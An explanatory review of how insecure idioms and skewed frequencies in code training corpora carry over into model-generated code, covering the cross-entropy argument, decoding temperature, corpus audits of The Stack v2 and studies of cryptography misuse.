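# How insecure and skewed training data shapes the code that language models write, and what dataset curation can change

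## How a code model turns training data into habits

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It writes one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of either) at a time, choosing each based on the request and what it has written so far. It learns programming from existing code, much of it from public repositories on GitHub, where companies, volunteers and students publish software of very uneven quality. Such models now write a lot of new software, including as agents, which are language models with tools for reading a repository, editing its files and running commands. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

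Public code contains many insecure idioms, which are common ways of writing something that work but leave a security weakness. For example, programmers often build a query in the database language SQL by joining strings. The query runs, but an attacker can change it by typing SQL into a form field. Carryover occurs when a defect in the training data reappears in generated code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, one of the first widely used code models, suggested that the model could pick up "bad habits" from its training data. The way these models learn largely explains how such habits form and how strong they should be.

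### Training stages, pairs and the vocabulary of weaknesses

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. Codex began as a GPT text model, which Chen and colleagues then trained in the same way on Python files from 54 million public repositories. They kept 159 GB after removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but none of these criteria concerned security.

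Instruction tuning comes later and uses pairs of requests and good answers to teach the model to do what a user asks. Many developers then add a stage that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the model writes several attempts at a task, a program checks them, typically by running tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

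A parallel pair is a training example with two matched parts, such as a request and its answer, a description and its code, or the same program in two languages. Pretraining corpora naturally contain many parallel pairs because programmers tend to put a comment or a docstring (a short description inside the function) next to the code it describes. A model learns from these pairs which code goes with which wording.

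Two public lists catalogue software security flaws. CWE, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists types of weakness, such as CWE-89 (SQL injection) and CWE-327 (use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm). CVE lists individual known vulnerabilities in particular products. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) used both lists to build a test for coding agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 115 flaws from public CVEs, each with its repair, added 35 that security experts had developed from their own companies' code, and sorted all 150 into 24 CWE types.

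Researchers find weaknesses in bulk with static analysers, programs that look for defects in code without running it. Bandit searches Python files for risky calls. Semgrep matches code against patterns that its users write as rules, and CodeQL turns a program into a database where an analyst can trace a value from a web request to the place where it does harm. These tools can scan millions of files, but they can miss real weaknesses and flag safe code because they analyse the form of the code and only partly model its behaviour. For that reason, Wu and colleagues preferred to grade programs by attacking them while they ran.

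### Three defects in a few lines each

The first example encrypts a string with AES, the standard block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes.

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES
from Crypto.Util.Padding import pad

def encrypt(key, text):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
    return cipher.encrypt(pad(text.encode(), 16))
```

The weakness is the choice of `MODE_ECB`. A mode is the rule for applying the cipher to a message longer than one block, and ECB mode encrypts every block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text become identical blocks of ciphertext. Someone who cannot read the messages can still tell which ones begin the same way, and an image encrypted this way often keeps its outlines. A sound alternative such as GCM uses a new random value for each message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Chen and colleagues counted ECB as clearly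 insecure in their tests of Codex because hardly anyone has a good reason to use it. It still appears in generated code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example from GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. Given a one-sentence request for AES encryption in Python, Copilot used ECB mode, padded the text with zeros and wrote the key into the source code.

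The next function copies a folder to a backup location and then deletes the original.

```python
import shutil, subprocess

def move_to_backup(src, dest):
    subprocess.run(["cp", "-r", src, dest])
    shutil.rmtree(src)
```

If the disk is full, `cp` fails and returns an error code. `subprocess.run` stores that code without raising an error, and the function never checks it before deleting the only complete copy. Adding `check=True` to the call would stop the program when `cp` fails. CWE classifies this as an unchecked return value. C programmers make the same mistake when they use the result of `malloc` without checking that the allocation succeeded.

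The last example has aged badly.

```python
import urllib2

def fetch(url):
    return urllib2.urlopen(url).read()
```

`urllib2` was the usual way to open a web address in Python 2. Python 3 moved its contents to other modules, mainly `urllib.request`, so a function that imports `urllib2` now fails with an import error. The import isn't insecure in itself, but it illustrates prevalence skew, an imbalance in how often alternatives appear in a corpus. Years of Python 2 code are still online, even though Python 3 dropped the module.

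The three defects differ in how easily a test exposes them. Any test catches `urllib2`. Only a test that makes `cp` fail catches the unchecked copy, and few people write one. ECB passes every functional test because decryption returns the original text.

### What the training objective predicts

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that follows in the corpus. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy loss.

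Take all the programs in a corpus that stand under one description, and let a fraction *p* of them use ECB. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to ECB under that description. Leaving aside the parts of the program that do not depend on the mode, the average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. A model therefore minimizes its loss by matching the corpus frequency. If 60% of the programs use ECB, a model that gives ECB a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.673. A model with better habits, which gives ECB a probability of only 0.1, has a loss of 1.424, and training would push that probability back towards 0.6.

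The same holds for any number of alternatives. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give the general form, in which cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. They add that instruction tuning on example answers minimises the same quantity. A curated set of parallel pairs should therefore pull the model towards the frequencies of that set, as pretraining pulls it towards those of the raw corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the result as a proposition and cautions that no real model reaches the optimum, because its data, size and training time are limited.

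The training objective has no term for security, so security can enter only through the description. If the description is "encrypt a string", the model learns to match whatever programmers have written under similar descriptions. Adding "with authenticated encryption" makes it match a different and presumably much more secure group of programs.

Wu and colleagues gave agents 450 programming tasks whose specifications never mention security, then repeated the run for four of the models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of them, the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose by between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from about 25% to 46%. These three models could evidently write many of the secure versions but did not do so by default, which fits an unprompted preference for the common idiom.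 That preference cannot fully explain the failures, however, because most tasks still failed after the reminder and the fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only 1.1 points. Wu and colleagues suspect gaps in the models' knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus holds 100 programs described as "encrypt a string", of which 60 use ECB and 40 use GCM. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives ECB a probability of 0.6. The code a user receives also depends on decoding, the rule for turning probabilities into a choice. The usual control is a number called temperature. In Lee and colleagues' formula, a temperature T amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

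At temperature 1, the model samples from its original probabilities, so 60% of the generated programs use ECB. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescaled to sum to 1, which raises the ECB share to 69%. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely option, so every program uses ECB.

Now let someone run a static analyser over the corpus and delete half of the ECB programs, leaving 30 against 40.

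| Corpus | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ECB, 40 GCM | 60% ECB | 69% ECB | 100% ECB |
| Half of the ECB programs deleted: 30 ECB, 40 GCM | 43% ECB | 36% ECB | 0% ECB |
| The same, plus 20 copies of one ECB file: 50 ECB, 40 GCM | 56% ECB | 61% ECB | 100% ECB |

The same filter can look weak to a researcher who samples at temperature 1 and complete to one who decodes greedily. Halving the number of ECB programs halves the odds of ECB at temperature 1 and quarters them at temperature 0.5, whereas greedy decoding always picks the more likely option. If the filter had removed 19 ECB programs, leaving 41 against 40 that don't use ECB, a greedy test would have found no benefit, but removing two more would have made the defect disappear. Real evaluations smooth this jump because they average over many descriptions, each with its own frequencies. Even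 so, under greedy decoding a filter shows an effect only on the descriptions where it changes which option is most likely.

Greedy decoding also turns a moderate imbalance in the corpus into an absolute one in the output, so a 60:40 split produces ECB every time. This is a biased mapping, a learned link from a task to one API or idiom that is stronger than its suitability for the task justifies. (An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.) ECB doesn't need a majority for this to happen. If the 40 sound programs were divided evenly between GCM and another good mode, EAX, the filtered corpus would hold 30 ECB programs, 20 GCM and 20 EAX. Greedy decoding would still return ECB every time because it would be the most likely single choice, even though four in seven programs were sound.

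The last row of the table shows the effect of duplicate files. Programmers fork repositories, paste whole libraries into their own projects and reuse the same snippets, so one file can appear in a corpus many times. The loss counts each copy separately, so 20 copies of one programmer's mistake weigh as much as the same mistake made independently by 20 programmers. In the example, 20 copies of a single ECB file reverse most of the filter's effect at temperature 1 and all of it under greedy decoding. Eleven copies would have been enough to make ECB the most common choice again.

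Measurements show the predicted effect of temperature. Lee and colleagues tested eight code models from 2022 and 2023 and found that every model wrote a larger share of secure programs at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, by 15 to 44 percentage points. For CodeGen2 16B, the share rose from 36% to 80%. They also report that secure API uses which occur in fewer than 5% of training examples made up 12.4% of the relevant output at temperature 0 and 28.7% at temperature 1. This is what one would expect if the insecure idiom was often the most common one and added randomness led the models to produce the alternatives more often.

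The size of the effect is harder to accept. If greedy decoding gives insecure code on 64% of prompts, and each prompt offers just two options, the insecure option holds more than half of the probability on those prompts, so at least 32% of the samples at temperature 1 should be insecure. Lee and colleagues measured about 20%. Perhaps several secure variants share the remaining probability, as GCM and EAX did above. The study's analysers may also miss weaknesses in unusual code, and each figure rests on only 81 programs.

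A model that already leans towards secure code should show the reverse pattern, and at least one does. *DeepGuard* (2026) describes a security training method and applies it to Seed-Coder-8B, a small code model. After that training, 93.2% of the model's output was secure at temperature 0.1 but only 88.7% at temperature 0.8, because the added randomness produced more of the less common, insecure code. A low temperature amplifies whatever is most common in a model's output, so neither a low nor a high temperature is inherently safer.

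### Where the idealised model breaks down

The derivation assumes that the corpus contains the user's request often enough to give the model a frequency to match, but most requests are new, at least in their details. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that cross-entropy determines the best prediction only for prompts that the training distribution covers. For other prompts, the prediction depends on the model's architecture. A model asked to encrypt a patient's notes will draw on programs for encrypting strings, passwords and files, in some mixture that nobody chose. Good practice in the training data for one kind of request may therefore spread to similar requests, as may bad practice that a filter missed.

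*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that small changes in a prompt's wording can switch the generated code between secure and insecure, even though the code still works. The effect persisted at temperature 0.8 with ten completions per prompt, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. A model that grouped requests by meaning and only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would not behave this way.

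A prompt can also contain code, which affects what the model writes next. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue insecure code with more insecure code, regardless of how capable it was. They tested the general idea with bugs by placing three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle errors than when they were correct, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Buggy code in the prompt changes the condition in the derivation, so the relevant frequency is now how often a program follows buggy programs in the training data.

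The effect is still large five years later. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill the gap, in 20 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code without the target flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. The average difference across five models was 35.4 points, though this rests on only 20 pairs from five projects. In a second experiment, which used new web applications and functionally irrelevant neighbouring code, insecure code lowered performance by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbouring code. Ignorance does not explain the effect, because agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. An insecure idiom in an agent's output may therefore come mostly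 from the open repository rather than the training corpus, so a cleaner corpus would not necessarily remove it.

The derivation does not apply to reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns reward, regardless of how often it occurs in the data, and that repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data and compared its confidence with its accuracy. Training on example answers cut the average gap between the two from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. The tasks were reading comprehension, general knowledge and school mathematics, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how far it applies to code.

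Suppose a model is rewarded for passing tests. Code that imports `urllib2` into Python 3 crashes and gets no reward, so the habit should fade quickly. Encryption in ECB mode gets the same reward as encryption in GCM mode, because both return the original text after decryption. ECB might even do slightly better, since the program has no random value or tag to store and so has fewer ways to fail. This kind of training would be expected to remove obsolete APIs but leave silent weaknesses about as common as they were after pretraining. The results of Wu and colleagues roughly match this expectation. Their six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%. They name the current focus on passing tests as a possible cause.

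Developers can include security in the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights test results at 0.6 and Bandit's findings at 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, however, Bandit found no problems in any program, so all of them received the same security score. Such a reward can discourage only the weaknesses that its analyser detects.

### Other causes of insecure output

An insecure program doesn't prove that the model learned the flaw from its training data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bridging Generation and Training* that training data is one of several contributors, and at least three others can produce the same flaws.

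Some libraries are insecure unless the programmer intervenes. In Java, `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` selects the insecure ECB mode with the standard provider, although "ECB" doesn't appear in the line. Wu and colleagues studied a similar case in which the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that reads uploaded YAML files. It used the SnakeYAML library's default constructor, which creates whatever Java objects the file specifies and so lets an attacker bring in harmful ones. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe constructor for the same job and passed both sets. One could still describe Kimi-K3's choice as a habit from its corpus, since human programmers use the default too. Changing the library is the more reliable remedy in such cases, because a safe default fixes the short call in both old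 and new code once projects upgrade.

Vague requests are another cause. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) graded prompts by how well formulated they were and found more vulnerabilities in code generated from the weaker ones, with both GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B and at every temperature tested. This effect is hard to separate from prevalence skew, because a vague request leaves the model to follow whatever is most common in the training data. But some requests omit information that no corpus could supply. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured tasks where the defence depended on a policy missing from the specification, such as which data a response may reveal (0.7% of attempts) or which internal addresses a server should refuse to contact (2.4%). They succeeded in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a check beside the code in question. The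 general reminder about security hardly helped with the unstated policies either.

Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed attempts, 20 for each model, to find the cause. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote validation code that didn't validate anything, and GLM-5.3 declared checks that it never called. These look like mistakes by a programmer who had the right idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The agents had no network access, and the researchers had removed the project's history and every other copy of the missing code that they could find. The code therefore most likely came from training data, though only the developers could check their corpora for the files. An analyser that only reports missing checks would record the same finding whether the model made a mistake or reproduced vulnerable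 code from memory.

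## Audits of what training corpora contain

Few developers of leading models publish their training corpora, so researchers audit public ones. The largest is The Stack v2, which the open research project BigCode assembled to train code models. It holds about 583 million distinct files in more than 600 programming and markup languages.

### Outdated files in The Stack v2

In *Cracks in The Stack*, the broadest audit of The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used programmers' records of their repairs instead of analysing the code itself. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies every version of a file by a hash, a short string computed from its content. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the hashes from The Stack v2 in World of Code, a research archive of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public projects. The archive also stores commits, the recorded changes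 that turn one version of a file into the next. If any project in the archive had changed a file that The Stack v2 contains, the archive supplied the newer version, even when the dataset's copy came from a different project.

They did this for the full collection and for a smaller, cleaned version that BigCode prepared for training. Most of the counts come from random samples of one in 128.

| | Full version | Cleaned version |
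|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a bug fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of the fixed files whose fix names a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Files that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |

Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole cleaned version of The Stack v2 for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, for which a later version fixes a known vulnerability. The commit messages for these fixes name 6,947 different CVEs. Half of the commits that updated files in The Stack v2 date from June 2020 or earlier, and BigCode built the collection in 2024, so most of the newer versions were already available. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore propose replacing old files with their fixed versions.

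The cleaned version has lower rates in every row, but the comparison can't show that deduplication reduced the proportion of buggy files, as the researchers claim. BigCode removed files that were almost the same as another file (near-deduplication), but it also filtered the result with quality rules and kept only 17 languages. Any of these steps could have lowered the rates.

Jahanshahi and Mockus use a crude method to recognise fixes. They count a change as a bug fix if its commit message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch", "error", "resolve", "correct", "problem" or a close variant, and as a vulnerability fix if it contains a CVE number. They checked 20 commits by hand and found three that were not clearly bug fixes. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 38%. They left a manual check of the CVE matches to future work. Those matches could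 include too many files and miss others. The method treats every file changed in a vulnerability fix as vulnerable, but such commits often also change a test or a neighbouring file. It also misses flaws that nobody has noticed and those repaired without mentioning a CVE, as happens in many projects.

Sampling also distorts the shares of bug fixes, because a file that hundreds of projects have copied and edited is much more likely to appear in a sample of commits than a file that one person edited once. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest multiplying the sample counts by 128, but for the cleaned version this would give about 97,000 files with a CVE fix, nearly five times the 19,944 they found in the complete search. Multiplying 17.3% by 17.3% gives only a rough estimate that 3% of The Stack v2 has a known bug fix available. The complete count of CVE fixes is more reliable because it does not depend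 on the sample.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Jahanshahi and Mockus treat a file that was never changed as a sign that nobody used the code, because the first version of a working program usually contains errors. They acknowledge that this is an inference. A short, finished utility may need no changes even if people use it.

### How vulnerabilities outlive their fixes

Copying helps explain why so many old files survive. When programmers paste a library's source files into their own project, later repairs to the library do not reach the copy. In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) call a flaw an orphan vulnerability if it persists in copied code after another project has fixed it. They traced four such flaws through World of Code.

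The most widespread vulnerability was in libpng, a library for reading PNG images, whose developers fixed the flaw in August 2017. More than three years later, 63,441 projects still had a version of the affected file from before the fix in their current code. Only 458 had moved to a fixed version. Another 28,376 had deleted the file, and 20,274 had changed it in ways that the search could not classify. Many of the vulnerable projects were forks or had been dormant for years. Reid and colleagues excluded forks, duplicates and projects without a commit in the previous 18 months, which left 1,457. They inspected 88 of these and confirmed the flaw in 82. The other six had removed or fixed the file since the archive's last update.

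The researchers then offered all 82 projects a patch. Seven accepted it, one upgraded libpng instead, two preferred to keep the vulnerable code, and the rest did not reply within the waiting period of up to two weeks.

The pattern was very different for Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Seven years after the flaw was repaired in 2014, Reid and colleagues found 121 projects with a vulnerable version of the affected file and 3,156 with a repaired one. Publicity, severity and the extra years may all have helped the repair spread. How often a vulnerability appears in a corpus therefore depends on how its repair spread as well as on how many programmers made the original mistake.

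Dormant projects matter as much as active ones in a training corpus, because the model learns from their files in the same way. Removing exact duplicates would merge identical copies of the libpng file, but it would leave all 951 versions that the search found from before the repair, because each has its own hash. Near-deduplication should remove most of them, but it could keep an unrepaired version instead of the repaired one unless somebody adds a rule to prevent that.

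Matching whole files also misses code that people paste in smaller pieces. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traces one such piece across GitHub. It is a code pattern with a path traversal weakness (CWE-22), which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a website is meant to expose. People also copy fragments from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) examined vulnerable C++ answers there and their migration into GitHub projects. It cites earlier work in which 49% of the copying was unattributed, so an auditor who finds a vulnerable snippet in a repository will often have no link to the original answer.

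### Misused cryptography in Java projects

In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) examined the code itself rather than its history of repairs, which can reveal only flaws that somebody has repaired. They collected 213 call sequences from 42 Java projects that use cryptography. A call sequence is the ordered list of library functions that a program calls for one task, and each one in the collection is paired with its description from the source code. They compared the sequences with rules that cryptography experts had written in the specification language CrySL, and with correct examples and rules from other research.

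These sources covered 206 of the sequences. Of those, 83 matched the correct form, and the other 123 (59.7%) contained at least one of six types of misuse.

| Type of misuse | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Starting a cipher without first generating its key in an approved way | The key may be unsafe |
| Insecure default | `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` | Java chooses ECB mode |
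| Incorrect encoding | Turning text into bytes without naming a character encoding | Integrity checks can fail on sound data |
| Incorrect randomisation | Using an initialisation vector (a starting value for the cipher) that is not random | An attacker can guess the value more easily |
| Incorrect method call | Building a key for DES, an obsolete cipher | An attacker can find the key by trying all possibilities |
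| Missing method call | Never calling `clearPassword` after making a key from a password | The password stays in memory |

Missing prerequisites were the most common type, and missing method calls were the rarest. One call that developers miss is `clearPassword`, and Tony and colleagues suggest they forget it because the program works without it. A missing `doFinal`, the call that completes an encryption, stops the program from working, so developers soon notice it.

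The 59.7% is not a rate of exploitable programs, because it includes incorrect encoding, which was about as common as insecure defaults. Tony and colleagues consider incorrect encoding less severe because it does not currently lead to serious attacks. Their count may be too low in one respect. They accepted `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` as safe when the program had first added the Bouncy Castle library, reasoning that this library defaults to a better mode. But Java puts a newly added library at the end of its list of providers, so the standard provider would normally still handle the call and use ECB. The sample is also small, and with about five sequences per project, one programmer's habits could account for several of them. Tony and colleagues call their categories preliminary.

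Tony and colleagues also tested what a model learns from this material. They used DeepAPI, an early neural network that turns a description into a call sequence, which had been trained on about 7.5 million pairs from Java projects on GitHub. They trained one variant further on their own 213 pairs and another on those pairs alone, holding out a tenth of the pairs at a time for testing. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap between two sequences and reaches 100% when they are identical. Against the sequences from GitHub, the original model scored 10.2%, the further-trained variant scored 26.3%, and the variant trained only on their pairs scored 37.6%. Against the corrected sequences, the original scored 7.5% and the variant trained only on their pairs scored 31.9%.

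Tony and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the higher scores as better security. Most of the human-written sequences contained a misuse, yet they scored 80.1% against their own corrected forms, because a single missing call barely changes the overlap. Nobody counted the misuses in the models' output, since the sequences resembled the correct ones too little for a count to mean much. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether models reproduce misuses from their training data. It does show that a general corpus can contain very little cryptography, since only about 2% of 10,000 sequences in DeepAPI's test data called a cryptographic function from the two libraries under study.

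### Why estimates run from 5% to 97%

Published figures for the share of defective code differ widely, often even for the same corpus. Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, ran two static analysers over three Python training sets. CodeXGlue is a filtered version of CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of functions with their docstrings. APPS contains solutions to programming puzzles, and Code Clippy contains whole files from GitHub.

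| Training set | Samples | Flagged by Pylint | Flagged by Bandit | Bandit's most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGlue | 251,820 | 97% | 5% | `assert` (56% of findings) |
| APPS | 117,232 | 69% | 1.6% | `eval` (49%) |
| Code Clippy | 139,655 | 39% | 10% | `assert` (75%) |

Pylint looks for code smells, which are signs of poor design or style that aren't necessarily faults. Its most frequent messages concerned undefined variables, bad indentation and long lines. Some of these messages appear only because the dataset separates functions from their files. A function loses its imports when it is extracted, so Pylint reports undefined variables in code that originally worked. Other messages are matters of taste, such as line length, which doesn't affect security. Pylint did flag 97% of the functions, but that figure has almost no bearing on their security.

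Bandit's figures are more relevant, but they also need careful reading. Over half of its findings in two of the sets were uses of `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so they are unsafe for checking a password but harmless in a test or a quick sanity check. Findings closer to security concerns were much rarer. In CodeXGlue, Bandit reported 1,233 error handlers that catch an exception and ignore it, or about one for every 200 functions.

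Bandit could not parse 53% of the Code Clippy samples, many of which were notebooks or formatted text with a Python file extension. It flagged about 22% of the samples it could parse, more than twice the published rate, which counts the unparsed samples in its denominator. Siddiq and colleagues checked 380 Bandit findings by hand, from both the training sets and model output, and judged 91% correct. They did not measure how many weaknesses Bandit missed, so the figures are not an upper limit on how common weaknesses are.

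The same divergence appears in other studies of CodeSearchNet. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, ran the analyser SonarQube on the collection's roughly 450,000 Python functions and found more than 200,000 code smells. About two thirds of them, 133,323, were names that broke a naming convention. The ten most common types also include long parameter lists and commented-out code, but no security weakness. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran Bandit on a quarter of the same collection to prepare a retraining experiment, and it flagged 6% of that quarter.

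Another retraining study, described in He and colleagues' 2026 review, applied 686 Semgrep rules to about 4.4 million Python functions and flagged 4.98%. The agreement around 5% is some reassurance that these scans measure something stable, but the true rate of insecure code may differ because pattern-based tools tend to miss the same flaws. A missing permission check, unlike a call to an outdated hash function, gives them no suspicious call to match.

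The 59.7% reported by Tony and colleagues also differs because it covers only code that uses cryptography, whereas Bandit's percentages cover all functions, including those that just sort a list or format a date.

### Where research is concentrated

He and colleagues tried to collect all research linking the quality of training data to that of generated code. They searched five databases for records up to the end of 2025 and found 2,298. Three of them screened the titles and abstracts, and full-text review left 122 papers. They added 12 more by checking which papers these cited and which cited them, then scored all 134 against eight criteria and kept 114. They chose the pass mark after the initial scoring, which is a weakness in an otherwise careful design, but it excluded only 20 papers.

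Most of this research is about whether generated code works. Of the papers, 74 cover the correctness of generated code, 27 its security and 11 its robustness, which includes unchecked errors and unexpected input. Robustness gets an even smaller share of the work on defects in training data, with 21 papers on incorrect code, 13 on insecure code and only two on poor robustness. Imbalances in what a corpus contains, including prevalence skew, are covered in 29 papers, more than any of these defects.

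He and colleagues then found 67 papers that link a particular data problem to a particular problem in the output. Ten connect vulnerable training code to vulnerable output, and two connect poor error handling in the data to the robustness of generated programs or the quality of generated tests. These counts reflect how often researchers have studied a link, and a heavily studied link may still be weak. The search also required papers to mention language models, which excluded studies of copied code such as that of Reid and colleagues.

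Audits of instruction-tuning data are even harder to find, although the collections are small enough to inspect. The closest work, *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), compares the effects of fine-tuning a model on different kinds of instruction data, including 1,200 synthetic programs that an automated judge had labelled free of vulnerabilities and the 20,000 examples of CodeAlpaca, a general set of coding instructions. Synthetic programs have no commit history, so the method that Jahanshahi and Mockus applied to The Stack v2 would find nothing in them. Among the audited sets, CodeXGlue and APPS, which pair descriptions or problems with code, are the most similar to instruction-tuning data.

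### What an audit cannot show

An audit measures the defect rate across a whole corpus, but a model reproduces the rate in code that fits the request, which can be very different. Suppose 2% of a corpus uses cryptography, as in DeepAPI's test data, and 60% of that code contains a misuse. A perfect audit would find cryptography misuse in only 1.2% of the corpus, but a model asked to encrypt a file would have learned mainly from bad examples. Similarly, a rate of one file in 4,400 with a known CVE could be irrelevant to most requests but decisive for a few.

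An audit of a public collection does not describe the data a given model was trained on, because developers mix several sources, repeat some and drop others. The Stack v2 is a good guide to the training data of models that used it, but a much weaker guide to that of closed models.

A defect that appears in both a corpus and a model's output may have a cause other than the corpus. Siddiq and colleagues examined a small model that had trained further on APPS alone and found that every type of defect in its output also appeared in APPS. For security, however, this result rests on two Bandit findings in 1,640 generated programs, 82% of which Bandit could not parse. Both findings were of common types that would probably appear in almost any corpus. Jahanshahi and Mockus state that they assumed an effect on models and did not test it. Testing it requires at least two models that differ only in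 whether their training data contained the defect, and He and colleagues found few studies that isolate a property of the data in this way.

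## Weak cryptography and poor error handling in generated code

A corpus audit shows what a model could have learned, so researchers also test the code it generates. Cryptography was an early test case because some settings are wrong in almost any program. Chen and colleagues prompted Codex models of several sizes to write code for AES encryption or to create a key for RSA, a cipher with one public and one private key. They collected about 30,000 programs, dropped some that looked likely to crash, and checked the rest with a script. They counted a program as clearly insecure if it used ECB mode or created an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits. Models of every size often wrote clearly insecure programs. The true rate of weak cryptography was probably higher than the measured rate, since a program with a fixed key would pass both checks.

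Insecure settings did not become clearly rarer over a roughly tenfold range of model sizes. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of an alignment issue, meaning that a model could do what the user wants but doesn't. The training objective could explain this, because a larger model matches the frequencies in its corpus more closely. If most programmers used ECB, increasing the model's size would not be expected to make it use ECB less. But the two checks can't establish that Codex was capable of choosing better settings.

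### Java security libraries, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, looked for many more kinds of mistake. They wrote 48 tasks for five Java security libraries and asked GPT-4 for 30 programs per task, without mentioning security. Of the 1,440 responses, 946 compiled and used the intended library. About 70% of those programs misused a security API at least once, including every one for 23 of the tasks.

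The researchers ran CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java cryptography, and reviewed its results by hand because it had found only 49% of the misuses in an earlier benchmark. They manually reviewed code using libraries that CryptoGuard doesn't cover, and three developers with security expertise checked the findings.

The review produced 20 types of misuse. Two of the most common fit into a few lines:

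```java
byte[] key = "0123456789abcdef".getBytes();
byte[] iv = new byte[16];
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES"),
       new IvParameterSpec(iv));
```

The key is part of the source code, so anyone who obtains the program can decrypt the data. The initialisation vector is always zero. CBC mode mixes each block of text with the previous block of ciphertext, and the first block with the initialisation vector. If that vector never changes, two messages that begin the same way produce ciphertexts that begin the same way, which brings back part of the weakness of ECB.

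GPT-4 used ECB in most programs for plain symmetric encryption. Java defaults to ECB, as Mousavi and colleagues point out, so the model did not necessarily choose it each time. It chose ECB where it wrote `AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding`, but where it wrote only `AES`, it may have been following the same habit or leaving the mode to the library. The study counts both forms as one type of misuse. Counting them separately would at least show how often the model specified ECB explicitly.

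Mousavi and colleagues also compare GPT-4 with human programmers. GPT-4's misuse rate for Java's main cryptography library was about 62%, and an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 Java projects on GitHub had found misuse in 64% of uses. Mousavi and colleagues suggest a possible correlation with the training data. The similar rates are weak evidence of this, because GPT-4's average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Its misuse rate was about 3% for random numbers and 100% for symmetric encryption, so a different mix of tasks would have given a very different average. The GitHub figure likewise depends on the mix of tasks in those projects.

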